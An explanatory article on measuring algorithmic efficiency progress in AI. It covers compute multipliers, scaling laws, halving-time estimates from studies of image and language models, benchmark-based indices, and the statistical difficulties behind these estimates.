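# Algorithmic efficiency progress in AI: how it is measured, why it is hard to forecast, and what secrecy adds to the difficulty

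## What algorithmic efficiency is and how a gain is expressed

Algorithmic efficiency in artificial intelligence is the amount of performance that a training method gets out of a given amount of computation. It rises when researchers find better network designs, training procedures or data that let a model reach the same ability with fewer arithmetic operations. Most of the literature calls this growth "algorithmic progress". *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes the name as probably a misnomer, since better data may account for more of the growth than better algorithms do.

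Measuring progress this way comes from older computer science, where programmers compare sorting algorithms by the number of operations each needs. Machine learning has no equally clean measure of difficulty, and its researchers mostly report record accuracy without the amount of computation used to reach it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) proposed holding performance constant and tracking the fall in the computation needed to reach it. They chose the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test images, and Hernandez and Brown counted the operations later designs needed to match that.

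### Compute, training and loss

A developer who wants a better model can spend more money, buy chips that perform more operations per dollar, or improve the methods and the data. Money and chips determine the training compute (C), which is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. For language models, a standard approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Two models with the same C can still differ widely in quality, and algorithmic efficiency concerns that difference.

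Language models are first pretrained, which means they learn to predict a very large body of text one token at a time. Post-training then adapts the model to tasks, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) describes post-training as drawing out abilities that pretraining has already created, but acknowledges that newer methods make the distinction less clear.

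Loss, or log-perplexity, is the standard measure of pretraining. The model reads text it has not seen before and, at each position, assigns a probability to the token that comes next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Since some texts are easier to predict than others, comparisons over time must use the same text. OpenAI uses a sample of its own code, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026).

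Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. OpenAI adds that step-by-step reasoning makes models drastically more capable without lowering their perplexity. An efficiency estimate based on loss therefore covers only pretraining.

### Compute multipliers and effective compute

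A compute multiplier is the factor by which an improvement reduces the compute needed for a given result. With a 3x multiplier, the same result takes one third of the operations. *Compute Multipliers* (2023) calculates that if chips cost $25,000 each, a 5% gain saves a company with 4,000 chips about $5 million. The gain may be worth more than the equivalent hardware, because chips in a larger cluster lose time communicating, so 20% more chips might deliver only 18% more speed.

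Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the multiplier formally. If an old method reaches some result with compute C and a new method reaches the same result with C/f(C), then f(C) is the multiplier at C. In practice, researchers plot performance against compute for both methods and measure the horizontal gap between the curves. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, did this with small models at five budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. They took the reference method's score at a chosen budget, found the smallest budget at which the newer method matched it, and divided the first budget by the second.

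Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a chosen reference method. It is the compute the reference method would have needed to produce today's model. Hernandez and Brown assumed the reference method could be given more compute, a larger network, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They estimated that the physical compute of the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while efficiency improved 25-fold, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. They call this the more speculative part of their paper. The factor of 25 comes from image classification, whereas the largest runs of 2018 included systems for playing games and processing language.

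A multiplier means little without a stated reference method, target and scale. The choice of reference can determine whether the multiplier grows at all. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers, the network design behind today's language models. Every model in the series uses a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only part of the network, and no new idea is introduced as the models grow. The multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, an older design that transformers displaced, but stays at 2x when measured against an ordinary transformer. A forecast of exponential progress relative to the LSTM could therefore be entirely correct even if efficiency relative to current models did not improve.

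*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises the worry that the measured gain depends on which benchmark defines a "level of performance". Hernandez and Brown's figures partly support this. Efficiency doubled every 16 months at AlexNet's accuracy and every 17 months at a higher accuracy on the same images, but every six months in machine translation. Small choices about the reference run can also change the result. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a gain of 30x between 2012 and 2019 instead of 44x.

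Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning they help large training runs more than small ones, so a multiplier measured for one of them in a small experiment does not carry over to a large run.

### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to the resources that go into training. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from one with separate terms for the size of the model and the amount of data:

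L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the part that no model could remove because the text itself is partly unpredictable. The other terms are the errors that come from a finite model and from finite data. If the developer always divides the budget between N and D in the best way, both errors shrink together as compute grows, and the formula reduces to one in compute alone, with a new constant A and the exponent a = αβ/(α + β):

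L = E + A·C^(-a)

Replacing C with effective compute makes the formula account for better methods as well as more physical compute. A 3x multiplier then lowers the loss as much as tripling the physical compute would. Ho and colleagues model this by letting "effective" parameters and "effective" data grow exponentially with the calendar year, even when the actual parameter count and dataset size stay the same.

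The reducible loss is L − E. Reducing it from R₁ to R₂ requires effective compute to grow by a factor of (R₁/R₂)^(1/a). With an illustrative exponent of a = 0.05, a cut from 0.40 to 0.30 requires a factor of (0.40/0.30)²⁰, or about 315. If physical compute grew 30-fold over the same period, efficiency must have supplied the remaining factor of about 10.5. Cutting the reducible loss by another 0.10, from 0.30 to 0.20, requires about 3,300 times the effective compute, and cutting it from 0.20 to 0.10 requires about a million times.

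Steady growth in effective compute therefore lowers loss by ever smaller steps. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, the reducible loss in this example falls from 0.40 to 0.357, then to 0.318, 0.283 and 0.252. The yearly improvement shrinks from 0.043 to 0.031 even though the underlying progress has not slowed. By the same logic, a loss curve that falls in a straight line over time implies that effective compute is growing by a larger factor each year.

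The size of these factors depends heavily on constants that nobody knows well. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 in their small transformers, and they cite an earlier study that found 0.154 with different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens. With an exponent of 0.093, the cut from 0.40 to 0.30 takes only 22 times the effective compute, and with 0.154 it takes six to seven times.

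The irreducible loss, E, matters just as much. If a laboratory reports that its total loss fell from 0.90 to 0.80, and the exponent is still 0.05, an E of 0.50 gives the 315-fold case, an E of 0.40 gives a factor of 87, and an E of 0.60 gives 3,300. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not know the irreducible loss for its own evaluation text. It also expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger gains in ability as models approach that limit, so a flattening loss curve would be poor evidence that capabilities had stalled.

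### Halving times and yearly factors

Researchers express the pace of progress either as a halving time, the time it takes for the compute needed for a fixed level of performance to fall by half, or as a factor per year. A halving time of h months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/h). Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of about 8 months for language-model pretraining, or 2.8x a year, which later writers usually round to 3x.

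| Halving time | Factor per year | Factor over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4x | 5.7x |
| 16 months | 1.7x | 13x |
| 8 months | 2.8x | 180x |
| 6 months | 4x | 1,000x |
| 3 months | 16x | 1 million x |
| 2 months | 64x | 1 billion x |

Small differences between annual rates compound into large gaps within a few years, and the fastest rates give absurd results if extended for long. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, reports rates of 16x to 60x a year, or halving times of roughly three and two months. But it derives these rates from models from 2023 to 2025, and its forecast covers only the following year.

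Two rates can also agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post about large language models (LLMs), compares three estimates that convert to halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, and argues that they describe different things. The first, by Ho and colleagues, concerns the training compute behind published models. The second, a guess of 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to include better use of hardware. The third, about 3x a year, concerns the cost of running models after training. The post is right at least that these similar figures are not three independent confirmations of one number.

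### Training, running and engineering

The efficiency of inference, which means running a trained model, is separate from training efficiency. Hernandez and Brown concentrated on training because they cared more about which systems people could build than about what the systems cost to operate. The two improved at similar rates in their few data points on image classification, but developers can trade one for the other. Reasoning models, for example, work through many intermediate steps before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, at a substantially higher cost per answer. Patel and Han describe the opposite trade, in which developers train frontier models on up to 100 times more text than would make the best use of the training budget, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper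 to run. A falling price per answer is therefore weak evidence about training efficiency.

Some engineering gains do not show up in a count of FLOP. FlashAttention, a way of organising one of the transformer's central calculations, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. A measure in dollars includes these savings, but it also includes other changes. In a public contest called DawnBench, the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in under a year. Hernandez and Brown point out that such a figure mixes better algorithms with better chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the hardware.

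An analyst can easily count the same efficiency gain twice. The 2026 post on LLM progress describes a hypothetical company whose chips run at 60% of their theoretical speed. When the company buys more chips, communication delays lower the figure to 40%, and its engineers work it back up to 60%. The engineers might fairly claim a 1.5x multiplier. But if an outsider has already credited the company with all the new chips at 60%, that estimate includes the engineers' gain, and multiplying by 1.5 would count it twice.

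### Algorithms and data

Efficiency gains come from many techniques. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations in just two models, Llama 3 from Meta and V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some, such as mixture of experts, change the model's architecture. Others improve the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, or use number formats with fewer digits, which chips process faster. Developers also filter their training text, for example with a small model that predicts which pages will help. Much of the work in post-training goes into reinforcement learning.

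DeepSeek-V3 combined several of these. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Epoch AI attributes the saving to a mixture of experts, a more efficient form of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to earlier ones) and lower-precision numbers. Chip-hours are a different measure from FLOP, though, and lower precision reduces only chip-hours.

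Separating the effect of better algorithms from that of better data requires an experiment that varies one while holding the other fixed. Patel and Han took published model recipes and datasets from successive years and trained every recipe on every dataset. Because the training data varied, they could not compare models by their loss on a fixed text, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Their multipliers are therefore specific to those benchmarks, and they note that tests of coding or problem-solving would probably favor quite different data.

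Distillation is a form of better data in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example in Epoch AI's guide to software progress, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute used to train that model. Counting only the small model's compute gives an enormous efficiency gain, but the small model could not have existed without the larger one.

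### Catch-up and frontier progress

Distillation is the clearest reason to separate catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model's capability. Frontier progress is the efficiency gain that lets the most capable model surpass all earlier ones. A distilled model can match its teacher with less compute, but distillation does not by itself produce a model more capable than the teacher.

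Catch-up is easier to measure than frontier progress. As MIRI explains, it takes only release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing what last year's methods would have achieved with this year's budget, and developers rarely pay to find out. Researchers usually train a series of small models with the old method and extrapolate along a scaling law, but the extrapolation may miss a great deal. Hernandez and Brown suggest that the game-playing methods of 2013 might have needed at least 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo to reach its level at Go. A catch-up measure that starts with AlphaGo, the first program to reach that level, leaves out that whole gain because it counts only improvements made after a model has reached the target.

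It is unclear whether progress should be faster in catch-up or at the frontier. Followers can distil existing models and copy published methods, and they know the goal is attainable. Catch-up also looks fast whenever the first model to reach a level used more compute than necessary. But MIRI notes that returns to extra compute may diminish steeply at the frontier, in which case a better method there could replace a vast amount of hardware.

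The rate of catch-up determines how soon a capability spreads to developers with smaller budgets, while the rate of frontier progress affects how far the leaders could get with the computers they already have. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies this distinction to laboratories that are short of compute. Copying the leaders' innovations or training on the output of their models mainly helps these laboratories keep up. To overtake the leaders, they would have to develop new algorithms and improve their data faster than their richer rivals do.

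## Statistical studies of published language and image models

The research behind today's estimates began with image classification. Hernandez and Brown took about 15 well-known networks, mostly open-source versions with their suggested settings, and trained each until it matched AlexNet's performance. They calculated the compute for each run by multiplying the number of operations per image, the number of training images, and the number of passes through them. EfficientNet-b0 needed the least compute, 44 times less than AlexNet, which means the compute required halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

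The networks improved on AlexNet in different ways. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes through the data but about 2.6 times more operations per pass, for a net efficiency gain of 4.3x. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations per pass. Measured efficiency also depended on the training settings. The suggested settings cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) abruptly after 30 passes, and many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly that point. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule, measured efficiency often rose by 2x to 4x, with little change in final accuracy.

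Only a few figures were available from other tasks. The compute needed to reach a given level of play fell 8x in about a year for Go and 5x in two months for the video game Dota 2. In each case, however, one research group was refining its own system.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used statistics instead of retraining. They collected published image classifiers with their accuracy, year, training-set size and estimated compute, and fitted a formula in which accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data. The compute part of the fitted formula is

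0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

with compute measured relative to AlexNet's. One year of progress therefore did as much for accuracy as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. Erdil and Besiroglu then refitted the formula to many resampled versions of the dataset. The average halving time was 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, or 1.4x to 8x a year.

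They suggest that the older estimate was slower partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, but their own figures give this little support. Their formula gives a halving time of 7.7 months at 60% accuracy (counting only the top guess), slightly below AlexNet's level, and 6.7 months at 80%. The halving time changes greatly only near the ceiling, falling to 0.67 months at 88%, because early methods could hardly reach that accuracy with any amount of compute. Hernandez and Brown give another possible reason for their slower estimate. Their version of AlexNet started from better initial parameters than the original, so it was harder to beat. In any case, the older estimate of 16 months falls within the newer interval.

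### From images to text

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. They gathered about 410 models from 226 papers, about 231 of which had a test result, a publication date, a parameter count and a training-set size. The main analysis used at most three models from each paper so that a few long papers would not dominate. The tests were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which share a set of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of English text. All three measure perplexity, the exponential of the loss.

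Their formula adds calendar time to both error terms of the scaling law:

L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−p(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−q(Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication date and Y₀ a reference year. The constants p and q describe how fast each error shrinks from one year to the next when the model and its dataset stay the same size. Effective parameters then grow at a rate of p/α a year and effective data at q/β. Since compute is roughly 6ND, the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute:

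g = p/α + q/β, with a halving time of ln 2 / g

The central estimates in the published version are p = −0.001, α = 0.083, q = 0.038 and β = 0.030. They give g ≈ 1.25 a year and a halving time of about 6.6 months, close to the median of 6.1 months that Ho and colleagues obtained by resampling. Almost all of the gain seems to come from better use of data, but this split is unreliable because p tended to be high when q was low in the resampled datasets, and only their combined effect was reasonably stable. The formula also cannot separate better data from better use of the same data.

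This calculation omits the irreducible loss, E, because Ho and colleagues set it to zero in their preferred version. Their data were too noisy to estimate it. When they included it anyway, the halving time was 5.4 months.

Ho and colleagues chose this formula from 15 candidates. Some let efficiency improve only for parameters or only for data, some gave each test its own rate of progress, and some let the scaling exponents drift over time. Varying the strength of regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme estimates, brought the total to about 90 variants. They compared these by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means fitting the formula to all the models except one, predicting the loss of the missing model, and repeating this for every model in the dataset.

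The preferred formula accounted for about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Its average squared error was about 0.048, against 0.063 for a version with no efficiency progress. This is decent evidence that something besides size and data improved over time, but much weaker evidence about the rate of improvement, because several formulas predicted almost equally well and implied quite different halving times. A formula with a separate rate for each test had a slightly lower error, 0.042, but Ho and colleagues preferred the simpler one because it gives a single rate.

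### Why the paper has two intervals

Both versions of the paper by Ho and colleagues give a halving time of about 8 months. The March 2024 preprint gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, while the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The second interval is wider, which looks odd because lowering the confidence level should make an interval narrower.

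The main explanation is that the two headline intervals cover different kinds of uncertainty. The first assumes that the preferred formula is right and asks how precisely the data determine its constants. The second also includes the disagreement between formulas. Each version of the paper contains both kinds:

| Version | Formulas included | Median | Interval | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
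| Preprint | Preferred one | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 (95%) | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| Preprint | Ten best variants | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 (95%) | 1.6x to 256x |
| NeurIPS | Preferred one | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%) | 2.1x to 12x |
| NeurIPS | One variant of each formula | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 (90%) | 1.4x to 133x |

Between the preprint and the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues also corrected errors in the dataset and changed how they combined the formulas. The preprint pooled the ten best variants, several of which could be the same formula with a different penalty. The NeurIPS version pooled the best variant of each formula, which better represents the disagreement between formulas. A footnote compares the old and new results, apparently using 95% intervals for both. The preferred formula's interval widened from 4.5–14.3 months to 2.4–14.8 months, and the combined interval widened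 from 1.5–17.6 months to 0.9–24.6 months.

The wider interval better reflects what the study established, although Epoch AI's summary for general readers gives the narrower one. Rounded to 2 to 22 months, it implies efficiency gains of about 1.5x to 64x a year. Over nine years, the slow end would give a 30-fold gain and the fast end an 18-quadrillion-fold gain. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end, so the slow end deserves to be taken more seriously.

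Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the central estimate implies that better methods improved models by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues point out that no comparison in their dataset shows a gain of even 10,000x. As a cruder check, they looked for later models that matched an older model's perplexity with less compute. The compute needed halved about every 12 months for matching Megatron-LM and every 17 months for matching ALiBi, two earlier language models. Both rates are slower than the central estimate, but these comparisons rest on few models, and a similar exercise in the preprint gave halving times from 6 to 15 months.

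### Dividing the credit

The share of progress attributed to algorithms depends on the order of the calculation. An analyst might start with AlexNet and change its year, compute and data, one after another, to those of a newer network. If the formula is nonlinear, the improvement from each change depends on which changes came before it. Shapley values, a technique from game theory, remove this dependence by averaging each factor's contribution over all possible orders, of which there are six for three factors.

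Erdil and Besiroglu found that algorithms accounted for between 25% and 71% of the gains in image classification, depending on which two networks were compared. The share was highest between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, which used the same amount of data, and lowest between ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L, a later network that used far more data. For language models, Ho and colleagues attribute 5–40% of the improvement to algorithms and the rest to more compute and data. The algorithmic share was 44% between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, slightly above their stated range, and 7% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3.

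The falling share does not mean that algorithmic progress slowed, because spending on compute grew faster from about 2018, which would shrink the share of algorithms even if they improved at a constant rate. Ho and colleagues tested for a change of pace by estimating separate rates before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. The later rate was always a little higher, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017, and there were too few data to detect modest changes. According to *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Anson Ho, the first author, thinks the drop in the algorithmic share after the transformer is not robust.

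### Time and compute rise together

Later models are usually also larger. If all the models of a given year used the same compute, and this amount grew by the same factor every year, no statistical method could separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of more compute.

Suppose loss falls by 10% a year while compute grows fourfold, and loss is proportional to C^(−a), where C is compute multiplied by efficiency. Different values of a can fit these data perfectly but imply very different rates of efficiency growth. With a = 0.05, compute growth accounts for about two thirds of the fall, and efficiency must have grown 2.1x a year to account for the rest. With a = 0.02, efficiency must have grown almost 50x a year, and with a = 0.07 only 1.1x.

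The problem is less severe in the real data, because researchers publish both small and large models in any given year, but Ho and colleagues still list the correlation as a limitation. They also tried a formula that used total compute instead of separate terms for parameters and data. The fitted exponent shrank to 0.004 and the halving time to between one and five months, because a very small exponent produces a very high estimated rate of progress. They had good reasons to reject this formula, since it treats a huge model trained on almost no text as equal to a balanced one with the same compute.

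Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after small experiments show how good their algorithms are. The formula assumes that all laboratories in a given year have equally good algorithms, so it attributes any difference in algorithm quality to size.

The direction of the error depends on how much data the laboratories with the best algorithms use. If they also use the most data, the formula overestimates the value of data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If a laboratory with better algorithms can outperform its rivals with less data, the errors are reversed. Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates that Ho and colleagues had collected. When the true rate was 45% a year, the formula gave 16.5% if data and algorithmic quality had a correlation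 of 0.5, and 93% if the correlation was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much algorithmic quality varies between laboratories, which Whitfill had to assume.

The preprint may overestimate the rate of progress, because it estimates the data exponent β at 0.04, whereas experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give about 0.37. The rate of progress is q/β, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate about nine times too high, and an 8-month halving time would become six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and it probably overstates the error, because the experimental exponent comes from a formula with an irreducible loss, while the preferred formula has none. Ho and colleagues doubt that this difference explains the gap, since adding the term barely changed their exponents, but they could not estimate the term well. Their own explanation is that about 80% of their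 models used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a range in which scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes.

### One rate for every scale

The formula also applies the same yearly gain to models of every size, which Ho and colleagues knew was a simplification. They calculated that the "Chinchilla" scaling law of 2022, which showed developers how to divide a computing budget better between model size and data, gave a multiplier of 1.25x at the size of GPT-2 and 1.6x at the size of PaLM, a much larger model. When they let the exponents change over time, however, the change was negligible. A version in which progress came only through changing exponents predicted about as badly as one with no progress.

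Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest instead that most of the total gain came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, whose advantage grows with scale. If so, the trend over time could reflect growth in compute rather than a steady stream of new ideas. The compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1x a year, enough to keep raising the transformer's multiplier over the LSTM without any new invention. The two explanations look the same in data where scale and date rise together.

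*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) used MMLU-Pro benchmark scores to test whether the benefit of extra compute has changed since late 2022. The estimated changes were all positive, but none was statistically significant. This result is compatible with a large shift in 2017, because transformers had replaced LSTMs long before the test period began.

### Old test sets and missing models

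WikiText and Penn Treebank allow comparisons of models across a decade, but researchers did not always use them in the same way. Switching from whole words to fragments of words could lower perplexity by about 30% in the same model, whereas a year of algorithmic progress lowers it by about 10%. Later models also processed longer passages at once, which makes the next word easier to predict. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the resulting reduction in loss may have been 10–60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress, though they regard the use of longer passages as partly an algorithmic achievement.

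About 85% of the models had trained on the training portion of the test collections, and roughly another 13% had trained on the test text as well. Restricting the analysis to the 85% gave a halving time of 5.7 months, so this contamination does not seem to drive the result. The choice of how to count training data is more troubling. The main analysis counts each token in the dataset once, however often the model reads it. Counting a token each time the model processed it gave a median halving time of 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 22 months. Ho and colleagues reject this count because a model learns less each time it repeats the same text, but a formula that allowed for these diminishing returns still gave 3.4 months.

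The dataset contains only models whose developers disclosed enough to estimate their compute. Few date from before 2017, and most used less than a thousandth of the roughly 10²⁵ FLOP that Ho and colleagues give for the frontier at the time of writing. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled and compressed models and any that looked up text in a database, because these scale differently. The 8-month figure therefore describes pretraining among well-documented, mostly low-compute models. Applying it to the most advanced laboratories requires extrapolating to larger scales and assuming that unpublished methods improved at the same pace.

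### How the estimate has held up

Results from Gundlach and colleagues still support the finding that efficiency improves quickly. Combining their experiments with extrapolation and earlier estimates, they account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 at the scale of notable models. That is about 2.1x a year, compared with 2.8x from the 8-month halving time. They put the remaining gap at 6.5x, but they compare their eleven-year gain with the 22,000x that Ho and colleagues calculated for the nine years from 2014. Over eleven years, an 8-month halving time gives about 93,000x, which makes the gap 28x, though the annual rates are still fairly close.

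The evidence gives less support to the idea that everyone benefits equally from algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues find a total efficiency gain of less than 100x for models trained with little compute, so a small developer cannot assume that its costs for a given result have halved every 8 months.

Looking back in 2026 for Epoch AI, Ho still judged that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but called existing estimates incredibly uncertain because they rely on limited observational data and "dubious statistical assumptions". One response has been to replace the old test collections with scores on many modern benchmarks, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) did. Its central estimate for the models with the best algorithms at each date was about 9x a year, with a range of 3x to 40x.

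## Trends in benchmark scores and prices

A single benchmark can track progress for only a few years. Early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to the maximum, so it separates only the models in between. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a longer period by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

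score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the difficulty is 140 and the slope is 0.2, a model at 130 scores 12% and a model at 150 scores 88%. With a slope of 0.5, the same two models would score below 1% and above 99%, so Epoch AI expects benchmarks with steep curves to saturate quickly. A fitting procedure finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the known scores. It can place two models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores connect those benchmarks.

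The index's units are arbitrary: Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two values fix the scale for all other scores. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, but the scores of older models are still imprecise. GPT-4 from March 2023, for example, has a score of 126, with a 90% interval of 121 to 130. Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian model in November 2026 to get better-justified uncertainty estimates, according to its *Our latest work*.

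An efficiency estimate also needs each model's training compute. The simplest method is to choose a score, find the least compute any model had used to reach it by each date, and measure how fast that minimum falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports this calculation in an appendix, with rates from 2x to 400x a year and a median of about 10x. It treats these rates as a rough check because the data were sparse.

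Its preferred method assumes that capability depends on training compute F and on the quality of the methods, b:

C = k · log(F) + b

The constant k is the number of points a model gains from more compute alone. Researchers estimate it from a family of models that differ mainly in size, then use it to calculate b for every other model. They divide the yearly growth in b by k to get the yearly growth in the logarithm of effective compute. The estimate of k is the weak point of this method because it rests on 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama.

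The Llama scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 show how much the estimated efficiency gain depends on that constant. The largest Llama 2 model scores 15 points above the smallest, for about ten times the compute. The largest Llama 3.1 model scores only 3.5 points above the next largest, for about six times the compute, or less than 5 points per tenfold increase. If better methods add 10 points a year with the same compute, the efficiency gain is about 4.5x a year using the Llama 2 slope and about 150x using the Llama 3.1 slope. Given this difference, the paper's range of 3x to 40x is not surprising.

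### The 16x to 60x estimate

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* relies mainly on the simple method. It takes compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks compiled by an independent testing firm. The main analysis covers 80 models released between March 2023 and September 2025, and excludes those with the least certain compute estimates. For scores at five-point intervals on the index, the author listed each model that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. A line fitted to the logarithm of their compute over time gives a yearly rate.

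| Index score reached | Record-setting models | Yearly fall in compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16x | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 70x | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 11x | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 9x | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 210x | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 17x | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 26x | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 16x | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000x | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 2x | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 11x | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 6x | 0 |

The median of these rates is 16x. The 60x figure is their weighted geometric mean, rounded from 57x. The author chose the weights by judgment, favoring levels where many models had set records. The lowest levels get less weight because the data include few weak models from before 2023. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, was the first model in the dataset to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, so the lines for those levels start with a model that was far better than necessary.

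The weighted average depends heavily on the level at 45 points, where the data span only seven months. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach that level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute. This difference does not mean that efficiency improved tenfold in a week. Leaving out this one level lowers the weighted average from 57x to about 25x but barely changes the median, so the median is the better summary of these data.

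Even 16x is far above the 3x a year that Ho and colleagues found, but their figure covers only pretraining, while the newer estimate also includes post-training. The newer estimate also compares models on skills that almost nobody trained them for in 2023, such as using software tools. It uses reasoning models' scores at their highest effort, without counting the computation they use to answer.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B did better on the benchmarks than the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about 11 times less training compute. That is equivalent to a reduction of about 46x a year. But the newer model generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index, against 8.5 million for the older one, and the run cost an estimated $38 instead of $3.40. The higher cost of use therefore offset part of the saving in training. Reasoning does not explain all of the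 efficiency gain, because the two models were already close in ability before post-training.

### What could inflate the catch-up rate

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The author removed both, which lowered the weighted average from 57x to 44x and left the median at 16x. Shah accepted that this refuted his claim, but still thought the drop in the average was large for two data points.

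Errors in the compute figures are harder to deal with. The method picks out the model with the lowest compute at each level, so it also picks out models whose compute has been underestimated. An early version of the analysis gave about 200x a year because of a few wrong entries in the database. Those entries were corrected, and the analysis was then rerun with one record-setting model dropped at a time to test how much the results still depended on individual models. The rate stayed high at most levels, but at 10 points, where only three models set the trend, it ranged from almost no progress to ten-million-fold a year.

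Missing models can also affect the trend lines. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model to reach Grok 3's level, but it is left out because there is no good estimate of its compute. If it used less compute than Grok 3, the line for that level should start lower and fall less steeply.

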